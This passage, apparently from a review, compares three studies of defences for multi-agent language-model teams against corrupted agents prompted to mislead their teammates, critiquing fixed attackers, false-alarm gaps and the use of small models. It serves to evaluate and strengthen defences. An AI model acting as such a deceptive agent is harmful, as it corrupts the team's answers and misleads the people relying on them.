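| | Wu and colleagues | Ebrahimi and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests whole teams | yes | yes | yes |
| Attackers know the defence | in separate tests | no | no |
| Results for clean teams | answer accuracy only | none | none |
| False alarm rate | none | none (it lowers weights and flags nobody) | none |
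| Corrupted majority | out of scope | up to four of five | no, at most three of seven |
| Comparison with one model working alone | yes | not with the judge | no |

All three avoid the criticism about single agents, but the one about false alarms applies to each in some form. Ebrahimi and colleagues' system never flags an agent as corrupted, but it could still reduce the weight of honest agents in a team with no adversary. Their tests don't cover this case because they always include at least one adversary.

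Fixed attackers partly limit these tests. Luo and colleagues' cooperating attackers adapt to each other's messages but are told nothing about the defence. Chu recommends letting the attacker query the defended system and refine the attack before the final test. Wu and colleagues' informed attackers come closer to this, but the paper describes no such refinement. It also reports that defended teams answered 86 to 88% of questions correctly against combinations of two ordinary attacks, but these combined attacks were also fixed.

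### Prompted attackers and older models

In all three papers, the usual attacker is an ordinary model told to mislead the other agents. This is easy to set up and makes clear which agents are corrupted. But the model's training may work against the instructions, and Ebrahimi and colleagues' adversaries were fairly easy to influence. A test should therefore include at least one attacker whose model has been altered.

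The size of the models also matters. Ebrahimi and colleagues chose models with 3 to 7 billion parameters partly because small models are easily misled, while models such as GPT-4 resist adversaries fairly well. Using small models makes the damage easier to see, but it means the tests measure how well the defence protects agents that are easily misled from unskilled attackers. Someone running a team of much stronger models has little reason to expect the same figures.

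It is hard even to predict whether the figures would be better or worse, because these tests use the same model for the attackers and the honest agents. When Luo and colleagues changed the model, they changed both how well the attackers argued and how easily the honest agents were persuaded. Undefended teams did far worse on common-sense questions with GPT-5-Nano than with Qwen-Plus, and either change could explain the gap. Testing each model as attacker against each model as victim would separate the two effects, but three models would require nine combinations instead of three. The owner of a real team could start with the most important combination, which is the strongest available attacker against the models the team uses.
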